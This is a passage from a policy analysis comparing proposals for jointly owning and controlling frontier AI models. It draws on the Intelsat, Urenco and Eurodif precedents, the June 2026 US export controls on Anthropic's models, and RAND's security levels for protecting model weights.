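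The Europeans had thought of threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. They accepted the American majority partly because the interim agreements obliged everyone to negotiate permanent ones later, when the Europeans correctly expected to be in a stronger position. The permanent agreements, which opened for signature in 1971 and took effect in 1973, capped the United States at 40% of the votes, however much it used the system. They also required COMSAT to hand management to Intelsat itself by 1979 and gave members a procedure for setting up separate regional systems.

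Forethought records no theft from Intelsat comparable to Khan's, and the partners were entitled to most of Intelsat's technical information anyway. The main exception was military information, because the armed forces ran their own classified satellites and American export rules made it hard for Intelsat, as an international organisation, to get technical information from them.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969. It had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade, until regional satellites and later fibre-optic cables took much of its business. Competition forced prices down in rich countries, and because Intelsat's rules barred price discrimination, it had to offer poorer countries the lower prices too. After the Cold War, the richer members no longer had much reason to support this arrangement, and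 Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

Forethought treats Intelsat as proof that countries can build a strategically important technology together. Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant country will sometimes share a technology it could have developed alone. But the United States shared because it wanted developing countries to use the satellites and give it credit for providing them, and a country that mainly wants to keep a technology away from others doesn't have that motive.

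### Urenco and the Khan theft

Uranium enrichment is closer to AI in that the same equipment has civilian and military uses. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a nuclear reaction. Most power stations need uranium with a few per cent of this isotope, while a bomb usually needs around 90%. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed, and a plant that makes fuel can be adapted to make bomb material.

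Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had each made progress with centrifuges before they signed the Treaty of Almelo in 1970. The treaty, which appears in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), gave each country the right to an equal stake in joint companies, which became Urenco. Each government also had one vote on a committee that had to agree unanimously on any proposal to send information outside the three countries, license its use there, or export equipment and materials.

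No partner could exploit centrifuges commercially outside the collaboration. A government with an idea for commercial research had to offer it to the joint companies first. If they did not accept within four months, it could do the research alone but had to offer them the results. The partners also promised not to help any non-nuclear state get nuclear weapons and not to let the joint companies make weapons-grade uranium. After ten years, a partner could leave with a year's notice, but the secrecy and safeguards rules would remain in force until the partners agreed on replacements.

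The partners' first security agreement, published by the Dutch government (1970), required each country to protect shared documents under its own rules. Those rules had to meet a common minimum standard, but the safety of the secrets still depended on the least secure workplace that held them.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, gained access to centrifuge technology through a Dutch subcontractor he joined in Amsterdam in 1972. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at the Almelo plant helping to translate German centrifuge documents. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of companies that supplied the parts. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict on a procedural point. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

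Khan later ran a black market in the technology, with customers in Iran, Libya and North Korea. The Congressional Research Service (2011) lists his network's sales among the failures of a 30-year effort to limit access to enrichment. Sierra Club's *Dangerous Liaisons* traces the design of Iran's centrifuge plant to Urenco's blueprints. Public Citizen's *Urenco Limited* (2004) notes that people have blamed lax security at Urenco for the spread to Pakistan. Both groups wanted to stop a new Urenco plant in New Mexico, but the broad story of the theft isn't in dispute.

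The three governments could veto any official transfer of the technology, but that did not stop Khan from stealing it. Most of the harm fell on countries that had never been members of the partnership. The partnership survived the theft, and by 2012 Urenco had nearly 30% of the world market for enrichment services, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013).

### Machines without the design

Urenco's owners later arranged to use their centrifuges in other countries without sharing the design. Under this "black box" arrangement, the host country receives working machines but is not allowed to learn how they are made.

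In 2003 France's state nuclear company, Areva, arranged to buy half of the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which took over the design and manufacture of Urenco's centrifuges. The purchase needed a four-government treaty, which came into force in 2006. The treaty text, in the UK government's *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007), requires the governments to ensure that nobody gains access to classified information by owning shares in ETC. According to the National Academies' *International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Centers*, France had no right of access to the technology despite owning half the company. Areva could order the centrifuges it needed and go on competing with Urenco in selling enriched uranium.

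ETC agreed to supply black-box centrifuges to plants in southern France and New Mexico. The National Academies explain that ETC could also open factories in the two countries to make the machines, but its own personnel would staff them. The New Mexico plant started work in 2010, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Facility Licensing*. Urenco's *USA* describes it as the only commercial enrichment plant operating in the country, which means the United States relies on a foreign design for its commercial enrichment.

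Some people in the host country can see classified information about the technology. Under a 2011 agreement covering any further plants in the United States, published as the UK government's *Agreement regarding the Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations* (2012), this information normally goes first to the American regulator, which needs some of it to license the plant. The US government promises to use the information only for the agreed purposes, and to return the technology only to the country or group of partners that sent it.

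American law also restricts what can leave. It treats some data from an enrichment plant as nuclear secrets, even when the plant uses somebody else's machines. The agreement therefore sets up a screening procedure:

1. The owners of the technology write a guide to the data they expect the plant to produce, based on their experience elsewhere.
2. An American citizen with the regulator's approval compares the plant's data with the guide before foreigners receive it.
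3. If something looks new, the American government holds it back and asks the owners to show that they already know it.
4. The regulator audits a random sample of what has gone out, usually once a year.

The owners of a design could therefore lose the right to see how their own machines behave abroad. A joint AI body might likewise lose the right to see what the models did in its host country if that country classified the information.

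*Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2017) judges the black box to be a viable way of using sensitive technology without spreading it. The record is encouraging, but France and the United States were easier test cases than a country that badly wanted a bomb would be. Both already had nuclear weapons and long experience of enrichment, so neither had much reason to break open the machines.

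### Eurodif and Iran

Only France knew the enrichment technology used by Eurodif, so the other partners had no design to steal. France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Sweden founded the company in 1973 to build one enrichment plant in France. Sweden soon left, and Iran took an indirect stake. The partners would finance the plant and buy its output, and they had seats on the decision-making board, but only France operated the plant.

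Eurodif's foreign partners did not work in the plant, which Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* sees as an advantage because it gave them little chance to divert technology or material. But they also had to vote on matters such as investment in new technology without understanding what they were being offered. Eurodif was based only on French law, while Urenco was based on a treaty as well as national law. In a report on multinational nuclear facilities, the IAEA (2005) pointed out that a state can repeal or change its own legislation if no international agreement binds it.

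The shah's government in Iran lent the French energy commissariat $1 billion, guaranteed by the French state, according to the court findings in vLex's *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif*. Iran also took 40% of Sofidif, a French-Iranian company that held 25% of Eurodif, giving it an indirect 10% share of Eurodif. The loan would have entitled Iran to buy 10% of the plant's enriched uranium, and in 1977 it paid another $180 million in advance for enrichment.

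Iran's revolution came in 1979, the year the plant opened. Ayatollah Khomeini's government had no interest in nuclear power at first. It cancelled the agreement, stopped paying and asked for its loan back, while France claimed compensation for the cancelled orders. The dispute lasted until the end of 1991, when Iran received $1.6 billion for the loan and interest.

By then Iran had changed its mind and wanted the fuel. In July 1991 its foreign minister was in Paris to complete the settlement and, at the last moment, asked for enriched uranium, according to newspaper reports in the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*. France refused, arguing that the supply contract had expired in 1990, and Iran was by then under Western sanctions. Iran never received any enriched uranium from Eurodif.

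Iran still kept its shares in EURODIF, but only as a financial interest. The French Foreign Ministry's *Statement on Iran's Position within EURODIF* explains that under the 1991 agreements Iran had no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium.

France and Iran both have reasonable complaints. Iran had cancelled its orders and left French firms with losses. But Iran had also helped pay for the plant and could not get fuel when it wanted some. It has used the episode ever since to argue that it must enrich uranium at home.

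The argument became important in the mid-2000s, when Russia offered to enrich uranium for Iran in a joint venture on Russian soil. Russia was also creating an international enrichment centre at Angarsk in Siberia, where foreign partners would own shares and receive a guaranteed supply but have no access to the technology. Kazakhstan joined first, in 2007. To Iran, the Russian offer looked much like Eurodif again. Iran may also have wanted to keep a route to a bomb open, in which case no guarantee of fuel would have satisfied it.

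### What carries over to AI

A thief gains far more from copying an AI model than Khan gained from taking centrifuge drawings. With the drawings, Pakistan still needed years to make or buy precise parts and assemble them into a plant. Even a government that seized one of the finished plants Baruch proposed might have needed 12 months to build a bomb. A thief needs only chips to run a copied model, and the owner, who still has the original, may not notice the theft.

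A black box is harder to build for AI. An engineer who opened one of ETC's centrifuges might learn a great deal but would still have to manufacture thousands more, whereas one who got the weights out of a sealed server would have the whole model. Structured access avoids handing over the server, which makes members more like Eurodif's partners, who were supposed to receive enriched uranium but never the machines. Even then, a model can leak through distillation, while nobody can work out a centrifuge's design from the enriched uranium.

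Nuclear inspectors can also check quantities of material. Urenco's partners agreed to safeguards that keep accounts of nuclear material, so inspectors have a reason to investigate if any is missing. An AI model can be copied without anything going missing, and counting the chips in a joint data centre would not show inspectors how many copies existed elsewhere.

Intelsat's members could share technical data because its satellites carried civilian telephone calls and television, while the American military had separate satellites for secret work. AI developers can't separate civilian and military uses as easily, because a model that can repair software may also be able to attack it. Forethought accepts that military uses make an AI version of Intelsat harder, and suggests limiting full technical access to a small group of founders, perhaps just the Five Eyes intelligence partners. The other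 members would then have something closer to the Eurodif arrangement.

Governments were also better placed to make deals about the older technologies. The US government controlled the rockets and had paid for much of the early satellite research, and the nuclear projects began with state programmes. The leading AI models belong to private companies, so a government that wants to put them into a joint body must first buy them, persuade their owners or take control by law.

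Some of the political lessons carry over to AI. Intelsat's founders went from an American law to a signed agreement in only two years because they began with a small group and put off the hardest arguments. The United States accepted less power later in exchange for control over early choices, such as the type of satellite. It might accept a similar exchange for AI if it expected its lead to shrink, but would have much less reason to if it expected its lead to grow. Its allies have some bargaining power that they lacked in 1964. Forethought notes that American developers depend on chips from TSMC in Taiwan and chipmaking machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Allies with more power may also hold out longer for better terms, however.

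The quarrel over the order of steps could easily recur with AI. The country with the best models will want to see that inspections work before it gives up its lead. A country that is behind will not want foreign inspectors in its data centres while the leader is still free to train. Baruch's plan had stages, but the United States would have kept its bombs until the control system was working. A staged AI agreement would need each side to give up something of similar value at each stage, so that neither would be badly exposed if the other stopped cooperating.

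Urenco and Eurodif also suggest that a country's bargaining position when it joins matters more than the size of its stake. Urenco's founders each contributed their own centrifuge work and shared the designs. France came late to the same technology and bought half of ETC without getting access to the designs. Iran had even less to offer Eurodif, apart from money. A government that wants access to a joint AI model should therefore secure that right by treaty, separately from its shares. The IAEA's report suggests that such an agreement should also specify when suppliers may refuse to deliver. The EU had no such protection when it lost access to Mythos in June 2026.

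## Who should own, store and use the models that a joint body builds?

Two detailed proposals divide ownership, custody, use and veto rights very differently. One would create an organisation owned mainly by governments, and the other would let people and governments everywhere buy shares in private companies.

### An organisation owned mainly by governments

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a complete design, called "Intelsat for AGI", with a draft treaty in plain English. Forethought published it as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong, but they are still useful because they let readers check whether the parts of the design fit together.

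The founding members would be the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries that matter to the chip supply: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan matters at least as much, but Forethought leaves it out to make China more likely to join. China, the EU and Taiwan could become ordinary members. Companies could buy shares but would get no votes.

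| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later investors, in stages | 23% | Countries only |

The organisation would own its models and other inventions, and would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build them. It would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks a large lead is worth it because the developers could then stop and start as needed.

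Members would need the organisation's approval to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP anywhere else, and would have to let the organisation check that they weren't giving the model the ability to automate AI research. This limit is a thousand times the one Hausenloy and colleagues suggested in 2023, and about 50 times the compute used to train GPT-4. The organisation could change the limit as algorithms improved.

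A non-member country would be "in good standing" if it verifiably kept to the training limit and did not attack the members. It could then buy access to some of the models, trade in AI products and receive part of the profits. The members would also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Forethought hopes that these terms would give outsiders less reason to steal the weights or start a reckless project. However, only members could buy advanced chips, and a country that lost its good standing would lose all AI-related trade. The members would vote on which countries were in good standing, and the draft treaty provides no court or arbitrator for a country that disagreed.

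### What 52% of the votes can do

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Major decisions include choosing the company that builds the AI, setting limits on the values it is trained to have, deploying a model, releasing its weights, and amending or enforcing the treaty.

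Suppose that every share carries a vote and that countries have bought all the later shares. The United States has 52 points out of 100. A major decision needs 66.7, so it must find about 15 more:

| Who votes in favour | Points | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52 | Passes | Fails |
| United States and all eight other founders | 67 | Passes | Passes by a third of a point |
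| United States and five founders with average shares | 61.4 | Passes | Fails: too few votes |
| United States and all later investors | 75 | Passes | Fails: too few founders |
| Everyone except the United States | 48 | Fails | Fails |

Members with more than a third of the votes can block a major decision. The United States always has that many. The other members would need more than 33 of their 48 points to block one, and the eight other founders have only 15 together. The head count protects the smaller founders, because any four of them can stop a major decision however few shares they hold.

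The other founders may need the protection of a head count from the first day. Nobody will have bought the later shares when the organisation opens, and companies that buy them can't vote. If only the votes that somebody can cast are counted, the total could be 77 points rather than 100. The United States' 52 points would then be 67.5% of the total, enough for a two-thirds majority on their own. Forethought's summary of its proposal includes the head count as a second condition, but the draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes, which could leave the other founders without any veto.

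The list of major decisions also omits starting or pausing a training run, so the United States could order either, within a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes. The list does include enforcement, so the United States could block any penalty against itself. Bernard Baruch tried to rule out this kind of veto in 1946.

MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, give a probabilistic argument for having several governments in charge. If each democratic leader has a 20% chance of having authoritarian ambitions, and four leaders would have to conspire to turn the project into a tool of autocracy, the chance that all four want to is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This calculation treats the leaders' ambitions as independent, although democracies can turn authoritarian at the same time and for similar reasons. It also applies only to decisions that need four countries.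 If one leader held 52% of the votes and could make ordinary decisions alone, the chance that someone with authoritarian ambitions controlled those decisions would still be 20%.

### Shares in a company under one state's law

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes doing without a new international organisation. Companies would keep developing AI, and people and governments around the world would buy shares in them. He describes this as close to the status quo. In one version, a single American company would absorb its competitors with the government's help, while in another, several companies would keep competing. Even rival governments could invest, perhaps up to 20% for any one country.

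Shares would come in classes with different voting rights. In Bostrom's example, a class A share has one vote, a class B share has ten and a class C share has 1,000. Anyone could buy class A shares. Class B and C shares might be limited to citizens of countries that had agreed to rules on responsible AI, with class C reserved for key parties. If 1% of the shares were class C and the rest class A, the owners of that 1% would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom would like both profits and votes to be spread widely, but the same structure would let foreigners own nearly all of a company without controlling it.

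The main attraction of open global investment is speed. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*, an online summary of the debate, estimates that governments could set up such a system in months, while an Intelsat for AGI would take years. Private investors could provide much of the money, and courts already know how to handle shareholder disputes. Existing AI companies might also prefer this system to working as contractors.

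The company would remain under the law of its home state, which Bostrom assumes will be the United States. The American government could forbid a product or stop development altogether. Other governments could vote their shares, regulate what the company sold in their own markets and, as a last resort, seize any of its data centres on their territory. But unlike the founders in Forethought's proposal, they would have no guaranteed say over a release.

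MacAskill and Hadshar doubt that the project would remain private. They expect the home government to step in once a company is close to AGI, probably in a hurry and without its allies. Bostrom sees the same danger, and his main defence is to attract rich and powerful investors, in the United States and abroad, who would lose money if the government took over. He would also add public promises, laws and treaties against nationalisation, and put ownership of some of the technology in holding companies abroad.

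### Locks on the weights

Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and dividing them among the founders, if this proves technically feasible, so that using them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. A common way to do this is to encrypt the whole file and split only the key. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting a key. The members choose a threshold, usually written as *k* of *n*, so that any *k* of the *n* shares are enough to recover the key and fewer reveal nothing about it.

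The case where two shares are needed shows how this works. Suppose the key is the number 7. Somebody draws a sloping line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each member one point on it. The first member gets (1, 10), the second (2, 13) and the third (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and see where it crosses the axis. One member alone learns nothing useful, since lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. A threshold of three needs a curve that three points determine, and so on. (Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which even the small clues left in this example disappear.)

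With nine founders and a threshold of six, the United States would need five partners to unlock the file, and any four founders could block this. If four founders lost or destroyed their shares and no other copy existed, the model could not be recovered.

Splitting the encryption key among members protects a model's weights only while they are in storage. Chips normally need the decrypted weights to run the model, so members must combine enough of the key to unlock the file for the data centre. Whoever controls the machines may then be able to copy the weights and run the copy without the key. Training also produces unencrypted weights, so members have to trust that nobody copied them before they were encrypted.

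Some chips can hold decrypted data in sealed memory and release it only to approved software. This makes copying harder, but the host state controls the building and the machines, and has as much time as it needs to attack them. Members could also run different parts of the model in different countries, so that no single data centre held the whole model. Producing each word would then require sending data between countries at least once, and the delay would slow training much more.

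Both proposals therefore add switches that turn the chips off. Forethought would give the leaders of all the founding members access to the switches, but doesn't specify how many leaders it would take to stop a data centre. If one is enough, any founding member, including New Zealand, could halt the whole project. In Bostrom's version, each country regularly sends the data centres a message signed with its own cryptographic key, and the data centres keep running as long as enough messages arrive. He suggests setting the threshold so that two-thirds of the countries, acting together, could stop the data centres.

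If a two-thirds rule governs both unlocking the stored weights and stopping the data centres, a cautious minority has much more power before a launch than after it. With nine countries, six have to agree to unlock the weights, so four can prevent it. But six also have to withhold their messages before the data centres stop, so even five can't stop a model that is already running.

The switches also work only on the chips that have them, and the United States has a great many chips that don't. If the American government copied the weights to an ordinary commercial data centre, the other members could turn off the project's own machines but could not stop the copy from running.

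Where to keep the weights is partly a choice between being robbed and being cut off:

| Storage plan | If the host turns on the others | If a thief gets in | If a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One host holds everything | They lose the model at once | There is one site to defend | It takes no weights with it |
| Every member has a copy | They keep their own copies | The least secure member exposes all of them | It keeps a working model |
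| Each member has a part | The host can't unlock the stored weights, unless it kept a copy from training or running them | One part is useless alone | The others must change the locks |

If every member has a copy of the model, any member can run it for its own purposes or retrain it to remove the safeguards, and the others can't veto this. Giving every member a copy therefore suits models that the members would be willing to publish anyway. Splitting a model's parts among the members is clearly better for a dangerous model that nobody is using yet.

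For a dangerous model in daily use, Forethought's design would in practice combine the second and third plans. It puts half of the organisation's computers in the United States and half in other founding countries. If the data centres outside the United States run the model, each has a usable copy, even if the members have split the key. This gives the host countries some protection against being cut off, but it also gives thieves more places from which to steal the model. A founding country that holds a share of the key but hosts no data centre benefits much less.

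### What the United States did in June 2026

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export law to restrict two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5 was a version for the public with extra safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the department's letter of 12 June required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model, but did not strictly ban foreign use. The government counted any use by a foreigner as a transfer, even inside the United States.

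Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Spencer Fane. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so everyone lost access to both models. Its other models stayed available.

A trusted partner had told the government about a way around Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies that partner as Amazon. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, compared the result to a working cyber weapon and accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor weaknesses, which other public models could also find. According to S&P Global, the Commerce official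 responsible for export controls later defended the order to Congress, saying it resulted from the government's own assessment of the risks.

On 26 June the department let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5. Its letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), also exempted foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reports that the company had promised to address the models' security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models.

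The letter cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

Neither fits the order well. The regulation concerns a short list of countries, while the letter covered every foreigner. The department had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export. A bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. The government could reply that foreigners can copy some of a model's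 abilities through distillation. The essay finds this reply weak because the export rules let companies show foreigners in the United States a program's machine-readable form, even though an expert can, with much effort, work out the source code from it.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The order had taken effect within hours, so the models had already been off for 11 days, and any court ruling would have come too late to prevent the shutdown.

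The government restricted OpenAI with a request rather than an order. It asked the company to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to approved partners at first. OpenAI agreed but objected to the practice as a long-term arrangement.

### What would stop a host state?

Anthropic's owners kept their shares. Most of Bostrom's legal protections are meant to prevent nationalisation, punitive taxes and forced sales, and none of these happened. A foreign government with 20% of the company would still have owned 20% on 13 June, but it would have been unable to use either model. Bostrom foresees that a host might restrict sales abroad, and argues that foreign shareholders would at least share in the profits. But a share of the profits does little to help a government that needs the model to defend its hospitals against hackers.

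The episode gives mixed evidence on whether investors would protect a company from its government. Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's main investors and supplies much of its computing power, reportedly raised the alarm. An investor with several interests won't always side with the company. But Rozenshtein noted a few days into the dispute that both sides wanted to settle quickly, the government partly because a long ban could damage confidence in the whole American AI industry. Commercial pressure may have shortened the ban, though it didn't prevent it.

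A treaty could protect members' access better than share ownership could. It could require the host to give the organisation a permanent licence covering all members and their staff, and send disputes to a tribunal outside the host's courts. The licence would have to cover staff because, under the terms of the June letter, a British or Japanese scientist working in an American data centre would have lost access to the model along with the foreign customers, unless they were a permanent resident. A determined government could still break these terms, but it could no longer claim to be applying its ordinary law. Forethought's draft does not address the host's export controls.

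Members would be in a stronger position if a copy of the model ran outside the host country. American export rules also cover transfers between foreign countries, so the copy would still legally be under American control. But the US government couldn't switch off a data centre in Britain or Japan run by local people. If the organisation had hired an American company to run all its data centres, as it could under Forethought's design, the company might have to obey a US government order wherever the machines were.

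The other founders could also threaten to withhold chips or chipmaking machines. Forethought lists this as one way to persuade the United States to join, and it might also discourage the host from seizing the project. But a host that seized the project would already have the chips it needed, and they would last for several years. If AI was improving as fast as Forethought thinks possible, the shortage would come too late to change much.

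These defences might still be enough against a government that wants to use the project to win an ordinary political or commercial argument. They are much weaker against a government that believes the model will determine which country dominates the world, which is the case Forethought and Bostrom worry about most.

### Dividing the benefits

Forethought would divide most of the profits in proportion to investment. It would set aside 10% for countries in good standing, divided half equally between them and half by population. If the organisation made $1 trillion in profit in a year and 150 countries qualified, the United States would get $520 billion and the other founders about $19 billion each on average. A country with 1% of the qualifying population would get about $830 million. A small, poor country might value its share highly, but it would have little influence over the technology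 that produced the money.

Bostrom argues that open investment would spread the gains more evenly than an American state project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, against 0.96 for a project in which all Americans, and no one else, had an equal stake. These figures don't cover a joint project like Forethought's, or measure influence when some shares carry a thousand times as many votes as others. Bostrom also points out that the company's home state would collect most of the tax.

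Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, objects that Bostrom's plan would reward the executives and early investors who made AI more dangerous. Bostrom answers that it might be bad to punish people financially for following their incentives, and that moral criticism is a better tool. He would accept higher taxes on them, though not rates close to 100%.

### Military use

Forethought wants the organisation to prevent "destructive or destabilising" uses of AI, and hopes that a monopoly would let it ban the worst ones. The draft treaty protects outsiders in good standing from attacks on their sovereignty but has no rule about what the members' own armed forces may do. Since deploying a model is a major decision, a founder's armed forces would presumably need six founders' agreement to use one openly. But the armed forces of a country with a data centre might secretly get access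 to the model, and the other members would find this hard to detect.

Bostrom expects the host government to insist on full access to the best models for national security purposes. It could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government put its own orders first, or place officials inside the company, as it does with defence contractors. A ban that covered only weapons work would still allow military uses such as planning logistics and breaking into computers.

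A company that disagrees with its host's armed forces about such uses is in a weak position. In March 2026 the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk after talks on a new contract broke down, and Anthropic sued. A joint body should be in a stronger position because several governments would back it. But its foreign members would be paying for technology that might give the host a military advantage over them, so they would need either equal access for defence or a ban on military use that inspectors could check.

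### Leaving and renegotiating

Shareholders in Bostrom's company could leave by selling their shares, but they would get a poor price if everyone else was selling because the host had just restricted the technology.

Leaving Forethought's organisation would be harder, and the draft treaty contains no procedure for it. The members would have to settle what happens to a departing country's money, its data centres and its share of the key, and whether it may start training large models again. They could encrypt the weights with a new key and destroy the old version, but the country's scientists would still know what they had learned. Urenco's founders kept their secrecy rules in force after any partner left, and an AI treaty would need a similar rule.

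Forethought would also make the arrangement temporary, with permanent terms to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. MacAskill and Hadshar favour this because people will understand the problem better by then and may have AI to advise them. Temporary terms helped Intelsat's European members, but here the delay could favour the United States. If AGI arrived before the permanent terms were agreed, and the American data centres already had a working copy, the United States would need its partners less than when it signed. With 52% of the votes, it could also refuse any amendment.

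If the United States withdrew, it would take half of the computers, more than half of the investment and probably the company doing the work. The remaining members could declare it no longer in good standing and end all AI-related trade with it, but this would probably hurt them more than it hurt the United States. They would still have the data centres on their own territory. With a threshold of six, the eight remaining founders could also unlock the stored weights without American help, if somebody had kept a copy of the encrypted file outside the United States.

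## Can a laboratory with members from many countries keep its technology from leaking?

A government can get a joint laboratory's technology without seizing the data centre or breaking the treaty. Its hackers or burglars could copy the model's weights, or its intelligence service could recruit a trusted employee. Its scientists could work at the laboratory for a few years and bring home what they learned. If the government has permission to use the model, it could also train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation.

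### Guarding the weights

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, set out the usual scale for measuring protection against theft in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each of its five security levels (SL1 to SL5) corresponds to a stronger kind of attacker:

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Secure logins and ordinary commercial security products |
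| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data; vetting of investors; four layers |
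| SL5 | Most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network; eight layers |

At SL5, only the copies of the weights that serve users may have any link to the outside world. Staff enter the secure area under supervision. The laboratory develops its own software and hardware or gets them from an extremely reliable source. If an important system breaks, staff leave it broken rather than connect an outside device to repair it. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

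A joint laboratory would have to decide which member's security agencies to ask for help with security. The American agencies are an obvious choice, but they would then know the laboratory's defences in detail, and the other members may want protection from them too. Vetting investors at SL4 would also be awkward under Bostrom's plan, which would let even rival governments buy shares.

Companies don't publish their security levels, as a speaker pointed out in *Security*, a talk for the research group FAR.AI. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading developers at roughly SL3. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology agrees that current best practice falls short of SL5, the highest level, and expects this to remain true until after AI can automate AI research. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first version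 of a standard for SL5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May.

Some companies' security claims are hard to check. xAI has said its security can stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing its critical model information, which would put it near SL3. The blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* calls this claim very implausible and criticizes xAI for not justifying it.

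A joint laboratory that adopted the companies' current methods would therefore start at about SL3, but its importance would attract the attackers that SL5 is meant to stop. Even SL5 might not be enough. RAND's experts mostly agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed about the highest. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers.

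### How long it takes to steal a terabyte

The weights, at least, are a large file, so they take a long time to steal over a slow connection. Suppose a model has 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and each takes up one byte. The file is then about 1 terabyte, or 8.4 trillion bits. A thief could send it out in 2.3 hours at 1 gigabit a second. At 1 megabit a second, the theft would take about 97 days, and the security team would have that long to notice it.

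This is why RAND's SL4 includes a limit on outgoing data. The limit has to be in the hardware, because a thief who has taken over the software could remove a software limit. Guards also have to stop people from bringing in storage devices, since a pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte.

Some of RAND's experts considered these limits extremely useful and easy to tolerate, while others thought they would be ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate use. Both views could be right, but for different laboratories. At about six bytes a word, a line of 1 megabit a second carries about 20,000 English words a second. That is enough to send 20 words a second to each of 1,000 people, so a laboratory that does research for its members could manage with it. A service with a million simultaneous users would need 1 gigabit a second, and a thief using just 1% of that capacity could copy the whole file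 in under ten days.

A joint body might therefore keep its strongest model behind a slow connection and offer weaker ones to the public. Forethought's proposal to have several host countries would make this harder, because the weights would have to travel between sites. Training one model across several sites would need constant, very fast connections.

A limit on outgoing data does not protect a short idea. A page of text explaining a better way to train a model might have 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits, and would cross the slow line in about a fortieth of a second.

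### Does a mixed staff mean more spies?

Suppose 500 people have enough access to leak something important, and each has a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%, in a year and about 92% over five years. The 0.1% is invented, but the calculation shows that a large laboratory can have a serious risk of leaks even if nearly all of its staff are trustworthy.

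People who oppose a multinational laboratory can point out that more nationalities give more intelligence services a way in. A service may find it easier to approach its own citizens, or to put pressure on relatives who still live at home. People in favour can reply that several laboratories already hold similar secrets, and that one well-guarded site might replace them all. The same sum can test both arguments, if half of the joint laboratory's staff are twice as likely to leak as everyone else:

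| Arrangement | People with access | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One national laboratory | 500 | 39% |
| Three separate laboratories | 1,500 | 78% |
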